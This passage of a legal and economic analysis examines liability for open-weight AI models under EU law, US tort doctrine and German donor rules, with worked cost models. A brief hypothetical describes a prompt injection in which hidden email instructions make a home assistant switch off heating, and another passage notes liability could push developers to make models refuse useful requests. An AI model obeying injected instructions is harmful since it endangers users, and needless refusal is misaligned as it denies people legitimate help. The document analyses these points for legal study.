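For safety work, publishing a model provides only some of the transparency that the legislators assumed it would. Outsiders who have the weights can run their own tests, but they cannot find out which tests the developer ran, what it discovered or which problems it decided not to fix. The authorities could have learned this from the technical documentation, but that is among the documents Article 53(2) waives. The public information on usage provides some of what is missing, since the Commission expects it to cover the model's capabilities and limitations.

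### Acceptable licences and monetisation

Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it permits only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate commercial licence for some uses. A limit on the number of users also disqualifies a licence. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 has such a limit, so it does not qualify here either.

Under the guidelines, a developer may verify users before granting access if it does not discriminate unfairly, and it may prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights if the restriction is proportionate. This is better for a cautious laboratory than recital 14 of the Directive, under which a free release might count as commercial if the laboratory asks applicants for personal data.

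According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a summary by a civil-society project on digital policy, the provider also must not monetise the model. The Commission interprets monetisation to include more than charging a price. For example, it covers models that are free for academics but not for businesses, that users can get only by buying support, or that are available only on a paid platform. Using people's personal data can also count, with an exception for security and compatibility like the one in the Cyber Resilience Act. Optional paid services do not count if the model stays free and fully usable without them.

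A company that publishes weights and separately sells hosting can therefore probably keep the AI Act exemption, although the same business probably makes it liable under the Directive. But Recital 103 of the AI Act treats paid services related to a model as monetisation without clearly excluding optional ones, and a court could follow the recital instead of the guidelines.

Commercial status also matters in the AI Act, because placing a model on the market requires a commercial activity. A provider that supplies a model wholly outside such an activity has no duties to be exempted from. But "commercial" has to cover more than monetisation here, because otherwise Article 53(2) would exempt only models that the Act did not cover anyway. A claimant under the Directive could use this to argue that a free, unmonetised model can still be a commercial product. The argument is reasonable but not decisive,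 since the Cyber Resilience Act treats unmonetised open-source software as non-commercial.

### Systemic risk

A provider loses the exemption if its model presents systemic risk, which broadly means that the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider may contest the presumption, and the Commission may also designate models below the threshold as presenting systemic risk. Meta reports that training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold.

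The provider of a model with systemic risk has all the ordinary duties and, under Article 55, several more. It must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that it will. Recital 112 says early notice is especially important for planned open-source releases, because compliance may be harder after release.

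For the largest models, safety work is compulsory whether or not anyone can sue, so an exemption from strict liability should have less effect on it. Below the threshold, where universities and hobbyists mostly work, a non-commercial developer faces neither strict liability nor a duty to document its tests. The threshold is a crude measure of danger, since better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation.

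Modifying a model can also create duties. The guidelines treat someone who fine-tunes a model as a provider if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original, which is far more than most hobbyists will use.

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, including by publishing the training summary. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* describes the template for that summary.

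### The amendments of 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change Articles 51 to 55, so the open-model exemption and its limits remain the same. It postponed most rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 or August 2028. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the regulation did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

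Those rules will affect open models indirectly. Under the amended Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt, except those that supply general-purpose models. An integrator could therefore ask an open developer for information that Article 53(2) would otherwise let the developer withhold. The legislators do not explain how this should work when the integrator has downloaded the weights without any contact with the developer.

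The same regulation bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban starts on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). It covers systems built to produce such material, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably produce it without significant technical modification. Suitable safeguards include cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse.

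Open-source systems are not exempt from the ban. Under recital 12, however, what a provider must do about reported misuse depends partly on how it released the system, and the recital mentions open-source releases. This is sensible because developers cannot repair copies on other people's machines, and they must still take precautions before release. But the ban applies to systems, so a developer that publishes only weights could argue that it has supplied a model rather than a system.

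### From a breach to a liability claim

Breaking a safety rule can also make a company more likely to lose a liability case. Under Article 10(2)(b) of the Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The defendant can rebut this presumption too, and the claimant still has to prove the damage and that the defect caused it.

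Suppose in 2028 a company sells a home assistant built on a university's open-weight model. An attacker sends the owner an email containing hidden instructions. The assistant obeys them and turns off the heating, and the owner suffers hypothermia. If the company knew about the weakness and shipped the assistant anyway, it breached the Cyber Resilience Act, and the court would presume a defect. According to recital 31 of that Act, failing to provide security updates can also lead to liability.

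The presumption is less useful against developers of open models. A developer's breach of the AI Act's copyright or training-summary duties would not help the owner's case, because those duties are not meant to prevent physical injury. A breach of the testing duties in Article 55 would be more relevant, though the developer could argue that those duties concern large-scale risks and not one person's accident. If the university is exempt from the Directive, the presumption does not apply to it. The threat of losing a lawsuit therefore gives commercial developers and integrators a further reason to comply with the two Acts, while exempt developers face only the regulators.

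| Law | What triggers the exemption | Duties that remain | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Status: open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity | None under the Directive; negligence claims under national law are still possible | Injured people, in national courts |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Status: open-source software that its manufacturer does not monetise | For stewards, a security policy, cooperation and reporting; for other non-commercial developers, none | National market surveillance authorities, which cannot fine stewards |
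| AI Act, general-purpose models | Licence: an open licence, published weights and no monetisation. Capability: systemic risk ends the exemption | Copyright policy and training summary; with systemic risk, all model duties, including testing | The European Commission, which can impose fines |

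## Doctrine: suppliers who charge nothing

Developers who are exempt from the Directive are still subject to general liability law. The United States has no equivalent of the Directive, and according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work*, bills to make software developers liable have mostly failed there. But victims can sue without a new statute under tort law, which compensates people for wrongs other than breach of contract. State courts developed most American tort law case by case, and they had to decide how to treat gifts long before free software existed.

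### Sellers and donors

American judges often rely on the Restatements, summaries of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges. Most states have adopted some version of section 402A of the Second Restatement of Torts. It makes the seller of an unreasonably dangerous, defective product strictly liable for physical harm, even if the victim has no contract with the seller. The rule applies only if the seller is in the business of selling such products and the product reaches the user without substantial change. A developer could therefore argue that it is not liable for versions of its model that other people have fine-tuned.

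Comment f to section 402A excludes the occasional seller, such as a housewife who sells a neighbour a jar of jam. Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, cites comment l for the view that the section also does not cover people who do not sell at all. The defendant must have been selling, but under the same comment the victim need not have paid for the product and may have received it as a gift from the buyer.

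Under Section 406, a manufacturer that gives its product away in the course of its business has "the same liability as if he had sold" it. It is unclear whether this includes strict liability, because the neighbouring rules on donors and lenders concern negligence. The Third Restatement, from 1998, is clearer. It extends product liability to businesses that supply a product without selling it, including those that do so to promote the product or some other commercial activity. Free shampoo samples are one example, and free model weights that attract customers to a company's paid hosting are similar. A university that publishes a model for other researchers has no such purpose and is probably outside these rules, so American law makes much the same distinction as the Directive without a special clause for open source.

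Section 405 makes donors outside business liable if they know, or have reason to know, that the thing they give is likely to be dangerous for its intended use. Taken alone, this rule gives a hobbyist a reason not to test a model, since a test might reveal a danger that the hobbyist would then have to disclose. The general duty of reasonable care limits the advantage of not testing, because a court may decide that a careful person would have tested the model.

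### Rulings on software as a product

Section 402A applies only to products, and American courts disagree about whether software is a product or a service. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) finds that no state court has clearly settled the question, though some prominent recent rulings favour claimants. In *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025), a Missouri appeals court held that a ride-hailing app was a product.

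The first major ruling on a chatbot came the same year, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued after her 14-year-old son had long conversations with the company's chatbot and killed himself. A federal trial court in Florida treated the chatbot as a product to the extent that her claims concerned the app's design, not the ideas expressed in it. It also let her pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component, the underlying language model. But the court decided only that the case could continue, and no appeals court will review its reasoning because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

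Judges in California have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. In 2023 a federal judge treated some of the platforms' design features as products, while a state judge refused to call the platforms products but allowed negligence claims against them.

All of these defendants were companies running their own services, so the rulings offer little guidance on downloadable weights or non-commercial developers. They do suggest that a business will not escape liability just by charging nothing. Lyft, for example, gives its app away but makes money from the rides.

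### Warranties and "as is" terms

Someone who buys a faulty product can also sue for breach of contract. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted, a merchant who sells goods implicitly promises that they are fit for their ordinary purpose. A private person who sells a used laptop makes no such promise, because the rule binds only merchants who deal in that kind of goods. Someone who gives a laptop away doesn't make the promise either, because there is no sale.

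Open-source licences complicate this, since the supplier may gain something even if nobody pays. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court warned against presuming that a free licence involves no economic exchange. Developers have therefore not relied only on charging nothing. The Code allows sellers to exclude implied warranties, and Choi reports that essentially all software licences do so. They also limit liability and supply the software "as is".

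Such terms can bind whoever accepts the licence. If a health-app company downloads a laboratory's model on these terms and has to refund its customers, it will struggle to recover the money from the laboratory. The terms matter a great deal because American courts have mostly left software disputes to contract law since the mid-1990s, particularly when nobody was physically hurt.

The waiver in the laboratory's licence does not bind the patient who follows the app's advice on ibuprofen, because the patient never agreed to it and nobody can sign away a stranger's rights. Under comment m to section 402A, the same principle applies to strict liability, so a disclaimer that the buyer accepted does not affect the injured consumer's claim. The licence may still help the laboratory indirectly. If it included a warning to integrators that nobody had tested the model on medical questions, a court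 might find that the laboratory had taken reasonable care. The patient's negligence claim would then fail because the warning was adequate, regardless of the waiver.

### The rise and fall of charitable immunity

American charities once had much broader protection. In 1876 the highest court of Massachusetts rejected a patient's claim against a charitable hospital over the treatment of his broken leg. The court reasoned that the hospital held its money in trust for the sick, and it relied on an English precedent that English judges had already abandoned. Seven states had adopted charitable immunity by 1900, 25 by 1920 and about 40 by 1938. This immunity protected institutions but not individuals who helped out of kindness. Minnesota refused to adopt it in 1928, on the ground that excusing charities from negligence was bad public policy.

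The decisive attack on charitable immunity came in *Georgetown College v. Hughes* (1942), in which a nurse sued a charitable hospital after a swinging door injured her. The federal appeals court in Washington asked why the law should excuse an institution but not an individual for the same lapse in the same service, and concluded that "the basis of the distinction cannot be charity." The court also thought that spreading the cost of accidents among everyone who benefits from an enterprise was fairer than leaving it with the victim. Cheap liability insurance had made this practical, since a hospital could pay a premium instead of risking its endowment. Most states have since abolished the immunity through their courts or legislatures, although Choi acknowledges that a 1987 *Harvard Law Review* article called reports of its decline exaggerated.

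The insurance argument is weaker for open-weight models. While a hospital knows roughly how many patients it treats and how often things go wrong, the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list the ways strangers will use it. Ramakrishnan expects this to make the risk hard to insure.

### Open source as a charity

Choi attributes the expectation that "open source" brings automatic immunity to this doctrine. He thinks critics of open models have encouraged the mistake by arguing mainly about whether those models deserve the label, which he believes should not affect liability at all. A donated model may benefit the public enormously, but the usual reasons for requiring due care still apply.

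This argument is persuasive against complete immunity but less effective against the EU's exemption. Charitable immunity protected hospitals that had been careless, whereas Article 2(2) of the Directive removes only strict liability. Choi's examples of a sensible compromise, the American laws on donated food and blood, also rule out strict liability while keeping liability for some degree of fault. The history he tells is therefore a good argument for keeping negligence claims against open developers, but it does not show that they should also be strictly liable.

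In *Tainted Source Code*, Choi answers several objections to holding open-source developers liable, including that they are volunteers, often without insurance or savings, who could have kept their code to themselves. Choi replies that tort law has never generally excused people because they were helping for free, and that someone who chooses to help a stranger must do so with reasonable care. He concedes that many contributors could not pay damages and that some are hard to identify, but regards these as obstacles to collecting money, not reasons to deny a duty. The volunteer objection also fits AI poorly, because the developers of the most capable open-weight models are mostly companies.

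Defenders of open source also point to its economic value. Choi cites an estimate that companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist. Defenders fear that lawsuits would drive away the people who maintain it. Choi answers that food and blood donations are valuable too, yet lawmakers kept some liability for fault. He also thinks open source now suffers from too much poor code. In one industry study, only 11% of projects were actively maintained. Liability might discourage careless amateurs and lead the main contributors to work more professionally.

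This last reply is speculative, because Choi gives no figures for how many competent maintainers would leave along with the careless ones. It is also harder to apply to AI. Few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch, so losing one careful developer could hurt outside researchers more than losing one of several million software projects. Atkinson (2025) disputes the underlying claim about value, arguing that open generative AI can reinforce existing concentrations of power instead of breaking them up.

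The remaining objection is that publishing code is a form of speech. American appeals courts accepted around 2000 that source code can be speech under the First Amendment, but most courts have given it only thin protection because code also makes machines do things. Choi therefore doubts that free speech would defeat a claim over harm caused by running software. Weights seem even further from speech than source code, since a programmer can learn very little from reading billions of numbers.

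Choi accepts an exception for code that researchers publish as part of genuine academic exchange, but academic work can later come into wider use. TinyImages, a collection of pictures from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began as a research project and became a standard resource for training image-recognition systems. Its creators withdrew it after discovering troubling flaws. Choi suggests that software may lose its academic status once people widely use it in real systems. If so, a university's liability for published weights could grow after the release, when it can no longer control the copies.

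### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main liability rule for foundation (general-purpose) models. He thinks it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Negligence also covers conduct that product liability misses, such as letting thieves steal the weights, and many open releases in which nobody sells or commercially distributes anything.

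His main objection to strict liability is that it makes developers pay for all the harm their models cause, although they capture only part of the benefit. He imagines a developer that gives a university the weights of its newest model. The university carelessly fine-tunes the model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives the wrong diagnosis. If the developer were strictly liable for this, it might stop sharing its models with universities.

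Some supporters of strict liability answer that governments could subsidise the benefits and still make developers pay for the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change a developer's decisions about particular abilities. Even a well-funded company would have a reason to make its model refuse useful coding requests if it had to pay whenever someone misused the answers. A subsidy precise enough to correct this would require considerable expertise to run.

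Negligence does not favour open release, however. A court could ask whether publishing the weights was reasonable when the developer could have offered an API or given access only to vetted researchers. Ramakrishnan argues that this corrects a perverse incentive created by the need to prove causation, which rewards the riskier form of release. If criminals use a model through an API to attack a hospital's computers, the victim may be able to identify the model from the developer's logs, but if they run downloaded weights on their own machines, the victim may never find out which model they used. Strict liability does nothing to offset this reward, whereas under negligence the developer also has to weigh the risk that a court will find the decision to publish unreasonable.

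This corrective does not help a victim who cannot show which model the attackers used. That victim will lose no matter how unreasonable the release was, so the court may never have to decide whether the developer was negligent. In such cases, open release would protect the developer from liability under either rule.

Negligence law does give a developer a legal reason to test. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI defends itself partly by pointing to the mental-health tests it ran before releasing GPT-4o. But test results can also hurt a developer, because they may prove that it knew about a danger and released the model anyway.

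Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that different applications and types of harm need different rules, rather than one dominant rule. Rules are easier to tailor to an integrator, whose product has a known purpose, than to the developer of a general model that strangers may use for almost anything.

### What a claimant would have to prove

A negligence claim requires a duty of care. Developers usually owe one if they create a foreseeable risk of physical injury, but they owe one for purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. The customer may have no claim against anyone under existing negligence law. He wants courts to extend the duty to cases where the model's behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.

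Judges also limit duties when a defendant supplies an ordinary product that someone else misuses. Car dealers, for example, do not have to check whether their customers hold a valid driving licence. A court might treat publishing a general-purpose model the same way, especially if the dangerous use was one of thousands the developer could have imagined. Ramakrishnan would not hold a developer liable merely because its model taught a beginner to code and the beginner then stole cryptocurrency. But he considers it indefensible that developers of general models should never be liable for misuse.

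A criminal's involvement does not automatically excuse a careless defendant. In *Ramirez v. Paradies Shops* (2023), a federal appeals court let a claim against a company over stolen personal data proceed because the company could have foreseen a cyberattack. A victim could similarly argue that a developer knew how cheaply users could remove its model's safeguards and should therefore have removed dangerous material from the training data or kept the weights private.

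Causation may be the hardest part. Even if a laboratory skipped a medical test, the patient with kidney disease must still prove that the test would probably have revealed the weakness, that the laboratory would then have fixed it, issued a warning or withheld the model, and that this would have prevented the injury.

American courts sometimes relax these requirements. Many presume that a user would have followed a warning that the manufacturer failed to give. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a prescription error gave her twice the maximum dose of a drug. The appeals court allowed the inference that the overdose had caused the disease, because such side effects are the reason the law treats overdoses as negligent. Ramakrishnan expects courts to be similarly lenient toward victims of AI harms who have strong evidence of carelessness. A developer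 that skipped an obvious test would then face a greater risk of liability, even if nobody could prove exactly what the test would have found.

He also proposes that clearly flawed behaviour by a model should be enough to bring a case before a jury without further proof of carelessness. A chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide would qualify, a medical model that suggests a plausible but mistaken diagnosis probably would not, and the advice to take ibuprofen falls somewhere in between. With open weights, the victim would first have to show that the flaw was in the original model and not in somebody's modified copy.

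### Donors under German law

German law is more lenient towards people who give things away. Under section 521 of the Civil Code, a donor is liable only for intent and gross negligence (an especially serious lack of care). German lawyers commonly treat the free supply of open-source software as a gift, so a company that downloads a laboratory's free model can expect less care than a paying customer could. The laboratory cannot remove the remaining liability with a standard "as is" clause, because German law does not allow standard terms to exclude liability for gross negligence.

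Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in a 1984 case about potato pulp that recipients could not avoid the limit by suing in tort, where ordinary negligence is normally enough. A factory had given a farmer the pulp as free cattle feed, and his bulls fell ill. He argued that the factory should have warned him about the risks of feeding it to them. The court applied section 521 to the duty to warn because the danger came from the gift itself. It also applied the section to the parallel tort claim, because otherwise the farmer could have bypassed the donor's protection by relabelling his claim.

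The patient with kidney disease, however, received no gift from the laboratory. The potato pulp ruling concerned a donor and a recipient, and its reasoning does not readily extend to a stranger who gained nothing from the donation. Ordinary negligence should therefore be enough for the patient's claim. The laboratory would then owe more care to the app's users than to the company that downloaded its model.

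## Economic theory: care, release and business form

German law holds a factory to a lower standard of care when it gives its potato pulp away than when it sells it. The economic questions are whether this makes the factory careless with what it gives away, and whether a stricter rule would stop it from giving anything. Most of the standard model for such questions comes from Steven Shavell, who teaches law and economics at Harvard. It separates the care people take in a risky activity, such as how fast they drive, from their level of activity, such as how often they drive. For an open-weight model, care is mostly safety work before release, and the activity is the release.

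Shavell (2005) sets out the model in *Liability for Accidents*. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, and h the harm from an accident. The total cost to society is x + p(x)h, and the best level of care, x*, minimizes this sum. Under strict liability, people pay for both their precautions and the harm, so they choose x*. Under negligence, a court treats x* as reasonable care. Anyone who spends less must also pay for the harm, while anyone who spends x* pays only for care, so people again choose x*.

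*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) shows that the two rules have different effects on how much people engage in a risky activity. Even careful drivers have accidents. Under strict liability they pay for the harm, so they drive only when a trip is worth the risk. Under negligence, drivers who take due care are not liable for the remaining expected harm, p(x*)h, so they ignore it and drive too much.

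This result favours strict liability, but it assumes that drivers receive all the benefits of driving, whereas a developer that publishes a free model receives only some of the model's benefits.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, and an accident would cause harm of 1,000 (the figures are illustrative and in arbitrary units). The chance of an accident is 2% if the developer takes no care, 1% with ordinary care, which costs 2, and 0.7% with extreme care, which costs 6. The expected harm is therefore 20, 10 or 7. Adding the cost of care gives totals of 20, 12 and 13, so ordinary care is best. Extreme care costs 4 more but reduces expected harm by only 3.

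The developer itself gains 5 from publishing, perhaps through a research grant. If it is exempt from all liability, it publishes without care and keeps the 5. If it is strictly liable, publishing costs it at least 12 on average, so it does not publish. Under negligence it spends 2 on ordinary care, owes nothing for accidents, and publishes for a net gain of 3.

The table scores each outcome as the release's value to everyone, including the developer, minus expected harm and the cost of care. Damages do not appear, because they only move money from the developer to the victim.

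| Rule | What the developer does | Release worth 30 | Release worth 15 | Release worth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption from all liability | Publishes without care | 10 | −5 | −12 |
| Strict liability | Does not publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negligence | Publishes with ordinary care | 18 | 3 | −4 |

The exemption does better than strict liability only if the release is worth more than 20, the expected harm from a careless release. It never improves the developer's own care, so its whole advantage comes from releases that strict liability would have prevented. The protection hypothesis therefore holds only if most exempt releases resemble the one worth 30. A release's value includes safety research by outsiders, but only what the release adds should count, and that may be very little if people can already download an equally good model.

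Negligence beats the exemption by 8 in every column, because ordinary care prevents harm of 10 at a cost of 2. Negligence does worse than strict liability only when the release is worth less than 12. In that case, the developer publishes a model that society would be better off without, because the developer does not have to pay for the remaining harm.

The exemption in the Product Liability Directive is milder than the one in the table because it still allows negligence claims under national law. A developer exempt from the Directive therefore falls somewhere between the first and third rows, depending on how often victims of a careless release would win. Skipping ordinary care saves the developer 2 but would expose it to an expected bill of 20 if victims always won, so care is worthwhile if at least one in ten would win. Because causation is difficult to prove, even that many may not win.

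### Benefits the developer cannot capture

Strict liability prevents the release worth 30 because the developer would bear all the costs and receive only 5 of the benefits. If it could charge users the model's full value to them, it would publish with ordinary care, and society would gain 18. *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability* (Hylton, 2008) builds a general theory on this point, in which the choice between strict liability and negligence depends partly on how much of an activity's benefits, as well as its risks, fall on other people.

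Vaccines are a possible precedent, because they also protect people who never buy them. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market or reduced their production. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) gives rocket launches, mobile phone towers and social media as other examples of technologies that developed with limited liability. But these successes do not show whether the technologies would have failed under ordinary liability, or how much harm the protected companies did.

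Grey argues in *Removing Torts* that those who want an exemption should have to justify it. Before protecting an industry, she argues, a legislature should identify the public interest at stake, establish how serious the threat from lawsuits is, examine what victims would lose, and limit the protection accordingly. In the example, the legislature would have to know that liability would stop the release and that the release is worth more than 20. Recital 14 of the Directive does not state how large the threat from lawsuits is.

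In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) favors keeping strict liability and adding subsidies, which Ramakrishnan considers too hard to target. If the government paid the developer exactly what each release was worth to others (25, 10 and 3 for the three models), the developer would publish the first two models with ordinary care and withhold the third. The results would be 18, 3 and 0, the best possible in each column.

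But the government would have to know each model's value before its release. If it paid every developer slightly more than 7, all three releases would go ahead with ordinary care, the same result as under negligence but at greater public expense.

The value of availability also matters in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026). In Gans's model, a bank receives early access to an AI model so that it can repair its software before an attacker uses the same AI model to find flaws. Liability for breaches determines how hard the bank works during this period. Gans finds that when general access to the AI model is more valuable, a shorter head start and weaker liability can both be justified. This supports the general point about availability, but liability here influences the bank's effort rather than the developer's safety work.

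### Developers with little to lose

The example assumes that the developer can pay damages of 1,000, but many students and small research groups could not. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

Under negligence, a careless developer has a 2% chance of losing its assets. Ordinary care costs 2 and removes that risk, so it is financially worthwhile only if the assets exceed 100. Under strict liability, care only reduces the risk from 2% to 1%, so the assets have to exceed 200.

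Limited assets also affect whether a developer releases its model. A strictly liable developer with assets of 150 publishes without care, since it expects to lose 3 and gain 5. One with assets of 250 takes ordinary care and still publishes, since its expected cost of 4.5 is less than the gain. Strict liability stops the release only when assets exceed 300. The developers that might withhold a model for fear of strict liability are therefore well-funded universities and foundations, while a hobbyist with no savings publishes carelessly with or without an exemption.

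The exemption can even increase care. A developer with assets of 150 takes no care under strict liability, but it would take care if it faced only negligence claims, because care would then protect it completely. Care would be worthwhile for the developer only if the victim of a careless release would win more than two times in three.

A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, limits Shavell's result. Shavell treats care as effort, which suits a volunteer who spends evenings testing a model. If care costs money instead, strict liability can produce more care than negligence, partly because a victim cannot claim money already spent on testing. In the example, this effect only lowers the threshold under strict liability from 200 to 198. It would matter more for a small laboratory that spends much of its budget on safety work.

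Shavell (2005, *RAND Journal of Economics*) considers requiring people to hold minimum assets before engaging in a risky activity. For free models, this remedy would bring back the problem the exemption is meant to solve. Students could not meet the requirement, and a strictly liable developer that met it would have so much to lose that it might not publish.

### Insurance

A developer with few assets has little reason to buy liability insurance. In Shavell's 1986 example, someone with $30,000 who buys cover for $100,000 spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses they would not have had to bear. Even if the insurer made no profit, a careless developer with assets of 150 would pay a premium of 20 for full cover to avoid an expected loss of 3. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer needs no insurance if it trusts the courts to recognise its care.

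A government could make insurance compulsory. If insurers could see how carefully each developer worked, they would charge 10 after ordinary care and 20 after none, and developers would take care. But care and the premium together cost 12, so a strictly liable developer that gains 5 would again not publish. If insurers could not see how carefully developers worked, they would charge everyone the same, and insured developers would have less reason to test, a problem economists call moral hazard.

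*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether insurers can improve safety despite moral hazard. Insurers can inspect a company, refuse cover, or charge less for good practice. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, expects insurers to make the most difference to catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, because customers already put pressure on companies over faulty products. He recommends compulsory cover for a few major developers through a specialised insurer, ideally one that they own jointly.

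That plan would leave out most of the universities and hobbyists that the Directive exempts. They might still want insurance against negligence claims, but the exemption removes most of the risk and with it much of an insurer's reason to ask for their test results. Geistfeld (2026) is less troubled by weaker liability. He argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability can leave potential victims worse off even if it makes AI safer, because it can raise their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth.

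### The effect on business form

So far the developer's status has been fixed. A commercial-status exemption also gives developers a reason to choose one status over another.

Suppose the developer could earn extra revenue by selling access to its model, on top of its private gain of 5. It would then lose the exemption and become strictly liable, paying 2 for ordinary care and 10 in expected damages. Staying exempt costs nothing, so the developer would sell access and take care only if the extra revenue exceeded 12. Without the exemption, a careful commercial release would be profitable if the extra revenue exceeded 7.

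| Extra revenue available | With the exemption | Without the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 7 | Free release without care | No release |
| Between 7 and 12 | Free release without care | Commercial release with ordinary care |
| More than 12 | Commercial release with ordinary care | Commercial release with ordinary care |

The middle row is the clearest case for the incentive hypothesis. Here the exemption keeps a project non-commercial and careless when it would otherwise have become a careful business and still released its model. The project also forgoes revenue that could have paid for maintenance.

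Negligence claims weaken this effect on care. If they work perfectly, the exempt developer already spends 2 on care and turns commercial once the extra revenue exceeds 10. The exemption then affects only how the developer organises its work. Commercial status does not guarantee care either. A company with assets of 150 would sell its model for any extra revenue above 3 and still take no precautions, because it could lose no more than those 150 under strict liability.

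Established companies might try to become exempt without giving up their revenue. Each exempt release would save a well-funded company 12, so it would be willing to spend up to that amount on lawyers and new legal entities, which would not improve safety. Whether this could work depends on how courts define commercial activity.

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) is the closest formal study of such a threshold, though it concerns regulation rather than liability. In it, a regulator exempts sufficiently open models and imposes a cost on the rest. One developer chooses how open to make its model, a second company fine-tunes it, and the two bargain over the revenue. Openness costs the first developer some of that revenue but improves its reputation.

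If the regulatory cost is high enough to make openness worthwhile, the developer opens the model exactly as far as the exemption requires. If the requirement is too strict relative to the cost, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the regulatory cost, which leaves both companies worse off without making the model any more open. If the cost and the requirement are both extreme, the developer withdraws the model. Capable models earn more when closed, so their developers need a stronger incentive to open them.

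By analogy, developers would cluster just below the level of business activity at which a commercial-status exemption ends. The exemption would also mostly influence developers of weaker models, who have less revenue to lose. The analogy is limited because the study does not model accidents and treats openness as generally good. Qiu and colleagues say that a regulator must also consider the safety risks of better models.

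### Reputation, altruism and customers

An exempt developer may still take care for non-legal reasons. Ordinary care reduces the chance of an accident by one percentage point and costs 2, so it is worthwhile whenever the developer would lose more than 200 from an accident. That loss can come from damages or from losing customers, grants or staff. An exempt laboratory that would lose 250 through harm to its reputation takes ordinary care and publishes, which moves it from the first row of the table to the third. If the loss exceeded 300, the laboratory would not publish even though nobody could sue it.

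Altruism works in the same way. A developer takes ordinary care if it gives harm to strangers more than a fifth of the weight it gives its own losses. Many people who build free models for the public may well care that much.

Developers may also misjudge the risk. Trout describes overconfidence as common in young industries with many start-ups. A developer that believes the chance of an accident is 0.2% without care and 0.1% with it expects care to prevent only 1 in harm, less than the care costs. Liability does little to correct this mistake. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay 2 in damages and gain 5 from publishing, so it publishes without care.

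Reputation and liability both depend on somebody tracing the harm to the developer. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish a disappearing defendant, who never reaches court, from a judgment-proof one, who cannot pay. In their example, the two problems have the same effect on care. If victims can trace only 15% of accidents, a rich developer behaves like one with assets of 150, and takes care under negligence but not under strict liability. Compulsory insurance does not help when the injurer can't be traced, because the insurer never receives a claim. Crimes committed with downloaded weights are hard to trace, so for these crimes an exemption may remove very little pressure to be careful.

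Customers can also give a supplier a reason to take care. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. In one example, the businesses are travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Any damage to reputation falls on the agencies rather than the supplier. The supplier still invests in safety because a safer model is worth more to the agencies, so it can bargain for a higher fee.

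Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may invest too little, because its safety training benefits every business and the fees do not fully pay it for this. He also finds that a compulsory minimum safety level increases investment, although a strict one reduces profits and might drive the supplier out of the market.

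A developer that gives its weights away charges no fee, so it lacks this incentive unless it sells hosting or other services. Exempt developers are therefore the least likely to have paying customers who insist on safety. Tsoy's model covers frequent, minor errors that more training data can reduce, but not rare disasters.

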